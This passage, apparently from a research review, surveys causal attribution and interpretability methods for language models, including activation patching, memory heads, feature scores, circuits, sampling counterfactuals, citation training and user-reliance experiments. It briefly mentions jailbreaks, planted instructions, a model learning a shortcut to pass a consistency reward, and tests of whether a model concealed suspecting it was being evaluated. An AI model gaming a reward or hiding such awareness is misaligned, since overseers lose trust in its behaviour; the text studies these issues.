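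Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. The later layers may never have received a zero from that component in training, so the answer can get worse because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is lost. Joshi and colleagues warn that the effect of a patch can also depend on its source and strength.

Patching and ablation can also seem to disagree. Suppose two attention heads each carry the city name needed for the right answer, and either head is enough to produce it. Patching one of them into a run where both are missing restores the answer, so that head is sufficient. Ablating either head alone in a normal run changes nothing, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ran only the patching test might mistake one head for the whole mechanism.

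### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers from memorised knowledge or from the context. In each prompt, they stated a false capital and then asked for the capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The memorised answer is Warsaw and the in-context answer is London. Pairing every country with every other country's capital gave 62,992 prompts.

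The main model, Pythia-1.4B, has 384 attention heads. Because the heads' outputs add up, one can calculate how much each head directly raises the score for "London" over "Warsaw". Yu and colleagues did this on 200 prompts and found some heads that consistently favoured the memorised answer, which they called memory heads, and others that favoured the in-context answer, which they called in-context heads.

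They then multiplied a head's contribution by a number α. A value of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 ablates it, and a negative value reverses what it adds. Across the full set of prompts, multiplying one memory head by −0.7 raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and reduced memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to about 50%.

The effect did not carry over to other kinds of fact. Yu and colleagues applied the same multiplier on CounterFact, a dataset with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". The model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer in-context answers, and more answers that were neither. Judging by the head's weights, the words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, so it seems to help supply place names rather than choose between memory and context in general.

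Even for capitals, the experiment shows only that the head can control the answer, not that it normally does. A multiplier of −0.7 puts the head in a state it would not reach by itself. Yu and colleagues also found a second memory head that gave similar results when they scaled it, but its weights showed no such clear pattern. They note that the heads they chose may have other functions and that other heads may serve the same function.

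*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this and related work using GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. A typical prompt redefines Australia's official language as Indonesian, then repeats the sentence without its last word for the model to complete. The paper confirmed that strengthening certain heads makes the true answer more common, up to a point. Beyond that point, the model increasingly gives neither the true answer nor the one in the prompt.

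The heads might produce this effect by suppressing statements that the model takes to be false, or by suppressing copying from the prompt, whatever it says. Both explanations predict more true answers when the prompt contains a false statement, so Campregher and colleagues separated them by using a true statement instead. Strengthening the heads suppressed the true answer as well, which supports the copying explanation. Earlier researchers' name for these components, "factual recall heads", was therefore misleading. The heads' effects also varied between subjects, especially in the larger model.

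A head's role can also change with the form of the conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared bare false sentences with coherent passages that elaborate the same false claims. Half of the most influential context heads for the bare sentences acted as memory heads for the passages. Its proposed method, JUICE, therefore starts by selecting heads with a consistent effect. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between two things a model has memorised, and found that patching selected heads worked better than patching whole layers. Targeting specific heads is therefore still useful, even though their roles can change.

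In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals test on 31 models without scaling any heads. As Yu and colleagues had found, larger models tended to rely more on memory. But small changes to the prompt could shift the answers as much as the intervention on the memory head. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, the same kind of paragraph lowered that share by up to 38.8 percentage points. Rephrasing the question changed the share of memorised answers in Qwen3-14B by 95 points.

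This makes it hard to say what a "memory head" would be a mechanism for. If a paragraph about plant cells can reverse a model's preference, a head's effect measured with one template may be a poor guide to its effect with another. The paragraph also passes a similar test of control, though it is clearly not part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

### Scores for internal features

A single component of a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large learned set. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as praise or French text. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but this doesn't reveal whether the feature affects the model's output.

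Intervening on every feature takes a lot of computation, so an attribution score that needed less and could predict the results would help. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, using movie reviews and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two simple classifiers to predict from the features whether a review was positive. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features.

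They then scored each feature's contribution to the classifiers' predictions with three methods. SHAP uses Shapley values. The other two, integrated gradients and gradient × input, use how fast the prediction changes as the feature's activation changes. To measure causal effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the score for "wonderful" changed relative to the score for "awful".

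For the neural-network classifier, the three methods' rankings of the features had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. Their correlations with the measured effects on GPT-2 were much lower:

| Classifier | Score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
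| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Linear | All three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

After correcting for the number of tests, only the two values of 0.28, the 0.26 and the 0.41 were statistically significant. The scores therefore gave some information about which features mattered, but almost none about whether a feature made the output more positive or more negative. The weights, which take no extra work to calculate, were the only significant guide to direction.

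The linear case shows clearly why agreement between the methods is weak evidence. For a linear classifier, all three methods reduce to multiplying a feature's weight by the difference between its activation and the average activation. If the weight is 2, the activation 3 and the average 1, every method gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. This exact agreement follows from the algebra, so it would occur even if the feature had no effect on GPT-2. Methods that share assumptions can agree approximately for similar reasons.

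Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a sentiment clause, the scores were fairly good at identifying the features whose activations changed, with an AUROC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted a sentiment word, the AUROC was only 0.52, perhaps because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

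The comparison has a weakness, because the scores explain the classifier while the interventions measure GPT-2. A score can be faithful to the classifier but wrong about GPT-2 if the classifier uses information that GPT-2 ignores. Joshi and colleagues describe such a case, in which researchers could read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy, yet removing that information had little effect on BERT's predictions.

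The measure of GPT-2's response was also imperfect, moving in the expected direction in only 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, which limits how high any correlation could be. The study covered one small model, one layer and one task, so it cannot establish how SHAP performs on internal features generally. It does show that researchers should not use one attribution method to validate another.

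### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even after direct interventions, several explanations may still fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

XOR can be built from simpler operations in different ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The two always give the same answer, so which one the network uses is a question about its internal steps.

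The first of two common strategies is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible part of the network by deleting the rest and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

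The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its steps in the network, using a form of activation patching. For example, one algorithm computes P ("at least one input is 1") and Q ("both are 1"), and outputs 1 if P is true and Q is false. On the inputs (0, 0), P and Q are both false. Replacing P with its value from a run on (1, 0) makes the algorithm output 1. A group of neurons is a candidate for P if patching its activations between the same two runs also makes the network output 1. A perfect match must pass every such test. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

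As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, but still left more than one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

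These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it, and some circuits may differ by a single connection. A network with two on/off inputs also provides very few cases for ruling out explanations. Still, some of the disagreement is real, because at least two different algorithms passed every test in the XOR network.

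Nobody could search a large language model this way. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be smaller in such models but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out.

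### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a claim about a model's internals should specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions they can make, and the explanations that would remain indistinguishable after those interventions. They illustrate the last point with two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal which one it is, but looking at the filings or weighing them won't.

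The experiment on the memory head multiplies the head's output on questions about capitals and measures the change in the share of in-context answers. The result doesn't establish whether the head chooses between memory and context, supplies place names, or suppresses copying. These explanations predict different results for CounterFact prompts and for prompts that contain true statements, so testing both could help distinguish them.

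Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. It shows what researchers can conclude at each level of the causal ladder:

| Level | What the researcher does | Conclusion that follows | Conclusion that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Information about refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
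| Intervention | Overwrites the activations and measures how often the model refuses | Changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) |
| Counterfactual | Takes one harmful answer and finds a change to the activations that would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

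A similar gap appears when researchers steer a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. Suppose they derive the pattern from examples in which the honest answers are also the more formal ones. Adding it may make the model more honest, but the pattern could represent honesty, formality or a mixture of the two. More examples of the same kind won't show which, but examples of honest answers in casual language might.

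Joshi and colleagues also argue that ordinary patching can't support counterfactual claims, because it lacks a structural causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict for claims about raw activations. The network's computation fully specifies how each activation depends on earlier ones, and nothing is random until a token is sampled. Changing one attention head and rerunning the same prompt therefore gives the probabilities that the original run would have produced with that change. The objection is stronger for claims about a concept such as honesty, whose causal rules no one has written down, or about an answer that involved random sampling.

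Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their methods. In 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores, the wording could suggest a higher level of the ladder than the method reached. This figure depends heavily on how one reads ordinary phrases. For example, the classification treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers only mean that a classifier can read the information. Leaving out some conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures the risk of misunderstanding and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

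Some researchers reply that interpretability doesn't need unique explanations. Joshi and colleagues attribute this pragmatic view to Neel Nanda and others, who in 2025 proposed judging methods by their success on measurable tasks chosen to serve a larger goal. If a method reliably detects deception or prevents harmful answers, it may not matter whether its explanation of the model is unique. Méloux and colleagues also consider this position reasonable. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

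Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if what it depends on still holds elsewhere. Several internal explanations may account for the success, and under some of them the method may fail in use. They cite the failure of classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features when the data changed. They argue that researchers who know which explanations remain possible can tell which assumption to check before relying on the method.

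The pragmatist can respond that we could just test the method on more varied data. Joshi and colleagues accept that such testing partly addresses the problem, and they have not yet shown that their framework can predict failures in advance. But the pragmatist still needs a way to choose which variations to test, and a list of the remaining explanations is a sensible place to start. Testing alone is also not enough when the possible failures are too rare or dangerous to try out.

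### What a sampled answer would have been

Random sampling creates a problem that better access to the model's activations can't solve. If a model outputs A with probability 0.6 on one prompt and 0.4 on a changed prompt, those probabilities don't determine how often the change would have turned an A into something else.

The answer could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of all cases. It can't be lower than 20%, because A has to become 20 points less common. It can't be higher than 60%, because the model says A on the original prompt only that often. To see how both extremes are possible, imagine that the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and says A on the original prompt if the number is below 0.6. The rule for the changed prompt could take several forms:

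| Rule for the changed prompt | Cases where A becomes something else | As a share of the original A answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same number; say A if it is below 0.4 | 20% | 33% |
| New number; say A if it is below 0.4 | 36% | 60% |
| Same number; say A if it is 0.6 or above | 60% | 100% |

Under every rule, the model outputs A 60% of the time on the original prompt and 40% of the time on the changed one, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell the rules apart, however often they run the model. The same problem arose in the seaside town example, where the counterfactual probability of a drowning depended on whether hot and cool days shared a random number.

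Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for the middle row. On his account, a language model's choice of token is truly random, so the original answer carries no information about what the model would have said to a different prompt. The way to find out is to run the changed prompt. This works for any model, including commercial ones that don't give users access to the sampling process.

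The alternative is to hold the random numbers fixed as part of the case, as in Pearl's counterfactuals. Beckers objects that this makes the answer depend on irrelevant details. If the program takes its random seed from the clock, the model's counterfactual output may differ between Tuesday and Wednesday, though nothing relevant about the model has changed.

According to Beckers, two research groups, led by Chatzi and Ravfogel, avoid the clock by using Gumbel-max sampling, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. They keep the same random numbers when they change the prompt. With only two possible answers, this gives the figure in the top row.

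The method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different answer can replace the original one only if the change of prompt raised its probability by a larger factor than it raised the original answer's. Beckers illustrates this with a model that picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely on either of two prompts. If the model picks 1 on one prompt, counterfactual stability implies that it would also have picked 1 on the other, whereas on Beckers's account it could have picked any of the thousand numbers with equal probability.

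Stability seems the better answer if we want to know whether the prompt made a difference. Beckers's account implies that the number would almost certainly have been different with the other prompt, even though the choice of prompt doesn't affect the probabilities. It also implies that the model would certainly have given the same answer to exactly the same prompt, but that even adding a comma would have led to a new draw.

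But Beckers points out that stability doesn't determine a unique answer either, because many ways of fixing the randomness satisfy it. In one of his examples, the original answer becomes impossible on the changed prompt, and the other two answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Gumbel-max gives them counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, and he sees nothing in the original answer to justify the shift. His framework can impose stability as an optional restriction without causing this shift.

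He recommends choosing according to the purpose. Holding the random numbers fixed can reduce the number of runs needed to compare two models, because less of the difference between them comes from chance. It is less suitable for finding a small edit that would have changed the answer, because it favours answers close to the original.

Most attribution methods can avoid choosing a rule, because the fall in the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.4 is the same under all three, and ContextCite and activation patching measure changes of this kind. Always picking the most probable token, as LIBERTy did when it generated its pairs of texts, also removes the ambiguity. The choice matters when researchers count changed answers. If they run the original and edited prompts once each, with fresh random numbers, the answer will change from A to something else in 36% of pairs. Running the original prompt twice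 would produce the same change in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs.

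## Trials of whether attribution makes answers more reliable

An accurate attribution may not help someone who wants correct answers. Learning that a model relied on the wrong sentence helps only if it leads somebody to shorten the prompt, retrain the model or distrust the answer, and if doing so reduces errors.

A convincing trial would use attribution to change a model or its prompts, then measure accuracy on tasks that were not used in making the change. It would also include a control in which the same model gets the same amount of extra training or computation but no attribution. Without a control, it is hard to tell whether attribution caused an improvement, because almost any training on a task improves performance on that task, and models often do better when they can make several attempts.

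### Fine-tuning on the results of an algorithm

Cai and colleagues' attribution scores had suggested that models rely on variable names and make little use of numbers. In *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the revised version of their study, they used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, to try to address this weakness. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to decide which of two variables causes the other, if either does.

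Each prompt defines two variables, X and Y, and gives LiNGAM's result on whether the residuals are correlated with the predictor when predicting Y from X and when predicting X from Y. LiNGAM is the algorithm that was always right in the researchers' earlier test with two variables. For every pair of variables, the researchers wrote one prompt for each of the four possible results, which produced 1,200 training examples from 300 pairs and 424 test items from another 106. The table gives the share of correct answers.

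| Where the prompt reports a correlation | Expected answer | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both directions | Direction unclear, so use your own knowledge | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| In neither direction | No causal relation | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Only when predicting X from Y | X causes Y | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Only when predicting Y from X | Y causes X | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
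| All 424 items | | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A small model overtook GPT-4 Turbo after 33 minutes of training, but the task did not require it to find anything in the data. The prompt included LiNGAM's result, which also determined the right answer, so a program of a few lines could look up the answer in every row except the top one. If the program guessed at random between the two directions in the top row, it would score about 87.5% overall, assuming one of the two is always right there.

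The top row is the only one that requires knowledge of the subject. About a third of Mistral's total improvement came from this row, and Cai and colleagues attribute that third mainly to learning the output format. With 106 items, a score of 0.58 is not clearly better than a coin flip.

Mistral did learn to follow the stated result when it contradicted common sense. GPT-4 scored only 0.44 when the expected answer was that Y causes X, apparently because it relied on its own knowledge instead. Following the algorithm helps only if the algorithm is right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a model's knowledge may be more reliable when data are scarce or incomplete. Someone who applied the rule literally to real data would always conclude that there is no causal relation, because of the flaw described earlier in the check for correlated residuals.

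The training did not improve performance on other causal tasks. The model scored 0.68 and 0.76 on two tests about causes of everyday events, and 0.62 on one about identifying causal events in a text, both before and after training. Cai and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the model had not forgotten anything.

Cai and colleagues didn't run a control that separates the value of the attribution from that of ordinary fine-tuning. One could train a second copy of Mistral on 1,200 causal examples chosen by someone who hadn't seen the attribution scores. Even then, any difference would be only partly due to the scores, because they don't specify what to train on. They also drew on the models' step-by-step answers, in which the models treated correlations as causes, and a reader could have thought of the same training data from those answers alone.

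### Checking and shortening with ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite, which estimates how much each sentence in a prompt contributed to an answer, to look for planted instructions and to help Llama-3-8B check and improve its answers. For the second use, they took 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two datasets in which much of the supplied text is irrelevant.

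To check an answer, the researchers showed the model only the sentences with the highest attribution scores and asked whether one could conclude from them that the answer was correct. They used the probability of "yes" as a confidence score and evaluated these confidence scores by AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The AUC was substantially higher than when the model checked its answer against the whole context.

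This procedure combines contributive and corroborative attribution. ContextCite finds the sentences that led to the answer, and the model then checks whether they support it. Suppose the model misreads a sentence about a bus and answers that a ferry stopped running in 2019. It is more likely to catch the mistake when given only that sentence. The check can't detect errors in the source, and if the model makes a true statement from memory, the check may reject it because nothing in the context supports it.

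To improve an answer, the researchers had the model rewrite it using only the sentences ContextCite scored highest. The average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, rose on both datasets. The benefit more likely comes from removing distractions than from removing misleading sentences, since models often have trouble using relevant information in a long text. ContextCite looks for the sentences behind the original answer, so a sentence that caused an error will probably still be in the shortened prompt.

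If so, a method that needs less computation might remove irrelevant sentences just as well. Both experiments mainly used the whole context as the comparison. A stricter test would compare against an equally short context, chosen by similarity to the question or by asking the model which sentences matter. It would also give the control the same amount of computation, since ContextCite has to run the model dozens of times for each answer.

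### Training models to cite their sources

Ablation can also supply a training signal. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used it to improve the citations that a model attaches to each statement it writes. They score a citation by

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E),

where r is the statement, C is the context and E is the set of cited sentences. The reward is the sum of two measures. One is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the cited sentences are missing, and the other is the change when only the cited sentences remain. The log-probability with the full context appears in both measures with opposite signs, so it cancels.

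The reward handles repeated facts well. In the ferry example, where the answer has a probability of 0.9 with either sentence and 0.1 with neither, citing one sentence gives a reward of log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, because the other copy stays in the context. Citing both gives log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. In the example about heights, where the answer needs both sentences, citing one gives log 0.1 − log 0.1 = 0 and citing both again gives 2.2. Citing everything relevant therefore gives the highest reward. But adding an irrelevant third sentence would leave the reward at 2.2, so the formula does not penalize irrelevant citations.

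Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 already able to cite. They had it generate ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They dealt with padding separately, by excluding long citations unless they consisted of a single sentence. Across five datasets, the method raised the F1 score for citations from 73.8 to 77.5. F1 here combines GPT-4o's judgements of whether the cited text supports the statement and whether all of it is relevant.

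They then trained the model on 2,000 documents with questions to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones. The trained model scored 77.9 without choosing among candidates and 79.1 when it also chose among them. Wherever the chosen citations were longer, they added random nearby sentences to the original ones so that the model could not learn simply to cite more. Training raised F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 71.5 with this precaution, but lowered it to 60.5 without it.

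One of their experiments has the kind of control that the ContextCite trials needed. It holds the candidate citations fixed and varies only the rule for choosing among them:

| How the citation was chosen | Citation F1 on HotpotQA | Average length in tokens, all five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original citation | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Most probable candidate | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Longest candidate | 65.1 | 139.8 |
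| Largest fall when the cited text is missing | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Best score when only the cited text remains | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Both measures together (the SelfCite reward) | 68.8 | 93.4 |

The improvement is good evidence that measuring what influenced a statement helps to find text that supports it. Every rule chose from the same candidates, so the improvement can't come merely from generating more of them. It also can't come only from citing more text, because the longest citations did worse. The comparison does favour ablation slightly, because the full reward takes two extra calculations per candidate and the rules based on probability and length take none.

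Better citations did not make the answers more accurate. Choosing a citation does not change the answer's wording, and the extra training raised the correctness score only from 69.6 to 69.8. When Llama 3.1 8B was taught to cite with examples from ContextCite instead of LongCite's training data, its correctness score fell from 71.7 to 64.6. The researchers suggest that the training set should also have included ordinary instruction-following examples.

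### Double counterfactual consistency

Some researchers try to improve causal reasoning directly, without first attributing a model's answers to anything. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers once more. The original and final answers should be the same. An invented example:

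- A baker makes 12 rolls an hour for 3 hours. How many rolls is that? (36)
- Suppose the oven breaks down after 2 hours. How many rolls now? (24)
- Suppose someone repairs the oven at once and the baker works the full 3 hours. How many now? (36)

Researchers can apply this check without knowing the right answers. A model that answers 32 both times also passes. Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage because it separates consistency from accuracy.

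Lin and colleagues argue that a model must get the middle answer right to get the final one right. This is doubtful when the model can see its earlier work, as it could in their experiments. Undoing the change restores the original question, so the model can repeat its original answer, even if it wrongly thought that the broken oven would leave 30 rolls. They recognise that a model may learn this shortcut when the check is used as a reward in training, and found that stopping training early was important for avoiding it. Asking the three questions separately would hide the original answer from the model, but would take more computation.

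The check can improve answers in two ways. Rejection sampling repeats the procedure until the original and final answers match, which took an average of 3.97 attempts. Reinforcement learning trains the model to pass the check more often. Lin and colleagues tried both on six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, the smallest with 3 billion parameters.

The clearest improvements were on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The alterations add either a condition that changes the answer or an irrelevant fact. On most models, both methods did substantially better than a single direct answer or a prompt with two worked examples. The Qwen models did worse on the problems with irrelevant facts, apparently because the worked examples disrupted their usual way of reasoning. These models improved when the prompt contained only instructions.

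The benefits transferred unevenly. On altered programming problems, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the original programming problems, the Llama models and Phi-3.5 Mini improved. On the original GSM8K, the method added little or nothing to the effect of worked examples, which Lin and colleagues put down to models having memorised those problems. The reinforcement learning results can't show how well the skill transfers to new questions, because the model trains on the same questions it is then tested on, though without being given the answers. All the problems involve arithmetic or code, so the study doesn't show whether the method would help a model notice a confounder.

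The comparisons also don't control for extra attempts. Direct answering uses one answer per question, whereas rejection sampling used about 12 (nearly four attempts with three answers each). Requiring two answers to match can raise accuracy without any causal reasoning. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. If we ask the question twice, both answers are right in 0.6² = 36% of cases, and both are the same wrong answer in 4 × 0.1² = 4% of cases. If we keep asking in pairs until two answers match, the matching answer is right 36/40 = 90% of the time. This assumes independent attempts, so real gains would be smaller, but a fair control would still use plain repetition with the same 12 answers per question.

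### How explanations and sources affect people's judgement

People may make fewer mistakes if they can tell which of a model's answers to accept, even if the answers stay the same. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their analysis plan in advance. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

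The first two columns of figures below show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The other two, calculated from them, show how often people would be right if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if Theta is right 90% of the time |
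|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from Theta. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Without either, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

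The best format depends on how reliable the AI is. Sources alone led to the most correct answers when the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the extra trust that explanations create would usually be deserved, and giving both sources and explanations would work best. The last column is based on the assumption that people would agree with a better AI at the same rates, which may not be true.

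When Theta supplied links, people opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source. Others found an answer more credible simply because it had links. The links came from the search engine Perplexity and led to real, relevant pages even when Theta's answer was wrong. A system that cites irrelevant or invented pages might therefore not offer the same protection against wrong answers.

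People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this result rests on few examples. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) later found that a short video presenting language models as machines made people less likely to rely on inconsistent answers.

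Theta's explanations gave reasons for believing an answer, and its links came from a different system, so neither showed what had influenced the answer. The experiment therefore tested corroboration. A similar experiment could test contributive attribution by highlighting the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores for some participants and sentences chosen by another method for others, then counting how many wrong answers each group accepts.

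### Predicting what a model will do

If a model refuses to recommend a hike "because the weather will be hot", a reader would expect it to recommend the same hike on a cool day. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. Researchers check the predictions against the model's actual answers, so they do not need to know its true reasons.

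In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance or the benefit of a second look. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

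Participants' comments suggest that they predicted GPT-4's next answer well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question, and badly when a persuasive detail had no bearing on that answer. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would also judge police work to be dangerous. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of similar reasoning.

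Explanations improved language models' predictions far more than people's. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to guess if they thought they had too little information, so some of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so testing with AI judges is a poor substitute for testing with people.

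In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on behaviour that arises in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, samples a model's responses to prompts taken mostly from real conversations, and another model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. CHIVE then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B stated that the code randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and these misleading names evidently caused most of the errors. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

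The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether the edit in each such experiment would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by no more than 15. Claude answered some questions after reading only the conversation, and others with help from one of three tools that translate a model's activations into words or named features.

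None of the tools improved Claude's predictions. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or when another model searched overnight for better ways to use them. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but their output almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, such a statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

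This result doesn't apply to causal attribution methods that intervene on a model, such as activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues excluded those because an intervention comes close to running the experiment whose outcome Claude had to predict. Earlier studies found tools like the ones tested useful for detecting unusual habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such habits often show up as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, among many other things.

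The experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer questions about whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including questions with planted hints and conversations from a source not used in training. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations, but not clearly better.

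The researchers also tested whether a model has special access to its own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. This suggests that the training taught general facts about how the models behave, which another model can learn equally well.

Training models to explain themselves in their own words had mixed results. The larger Qwen model became better at saying whether a hint had influenced its answer (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not improve. The new explanations helped weak models predict other behaviour, but they misled strong models because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. The training was not meant to make the models' original answers more accurate.

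### Use in released models

The trials described here all took place under experimental conditions, and none measured whether attribution reduces errors in a product that people use every day. Developers already use related tools to examine models before release. Karvonen and colleagues cite the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are Anthropic's reports on its tests of each model. In those tests, Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate, for example, whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't mention it. No one knows the right answer to such a question, and the system cards mostly present the findings with warnings about how far to trust them.

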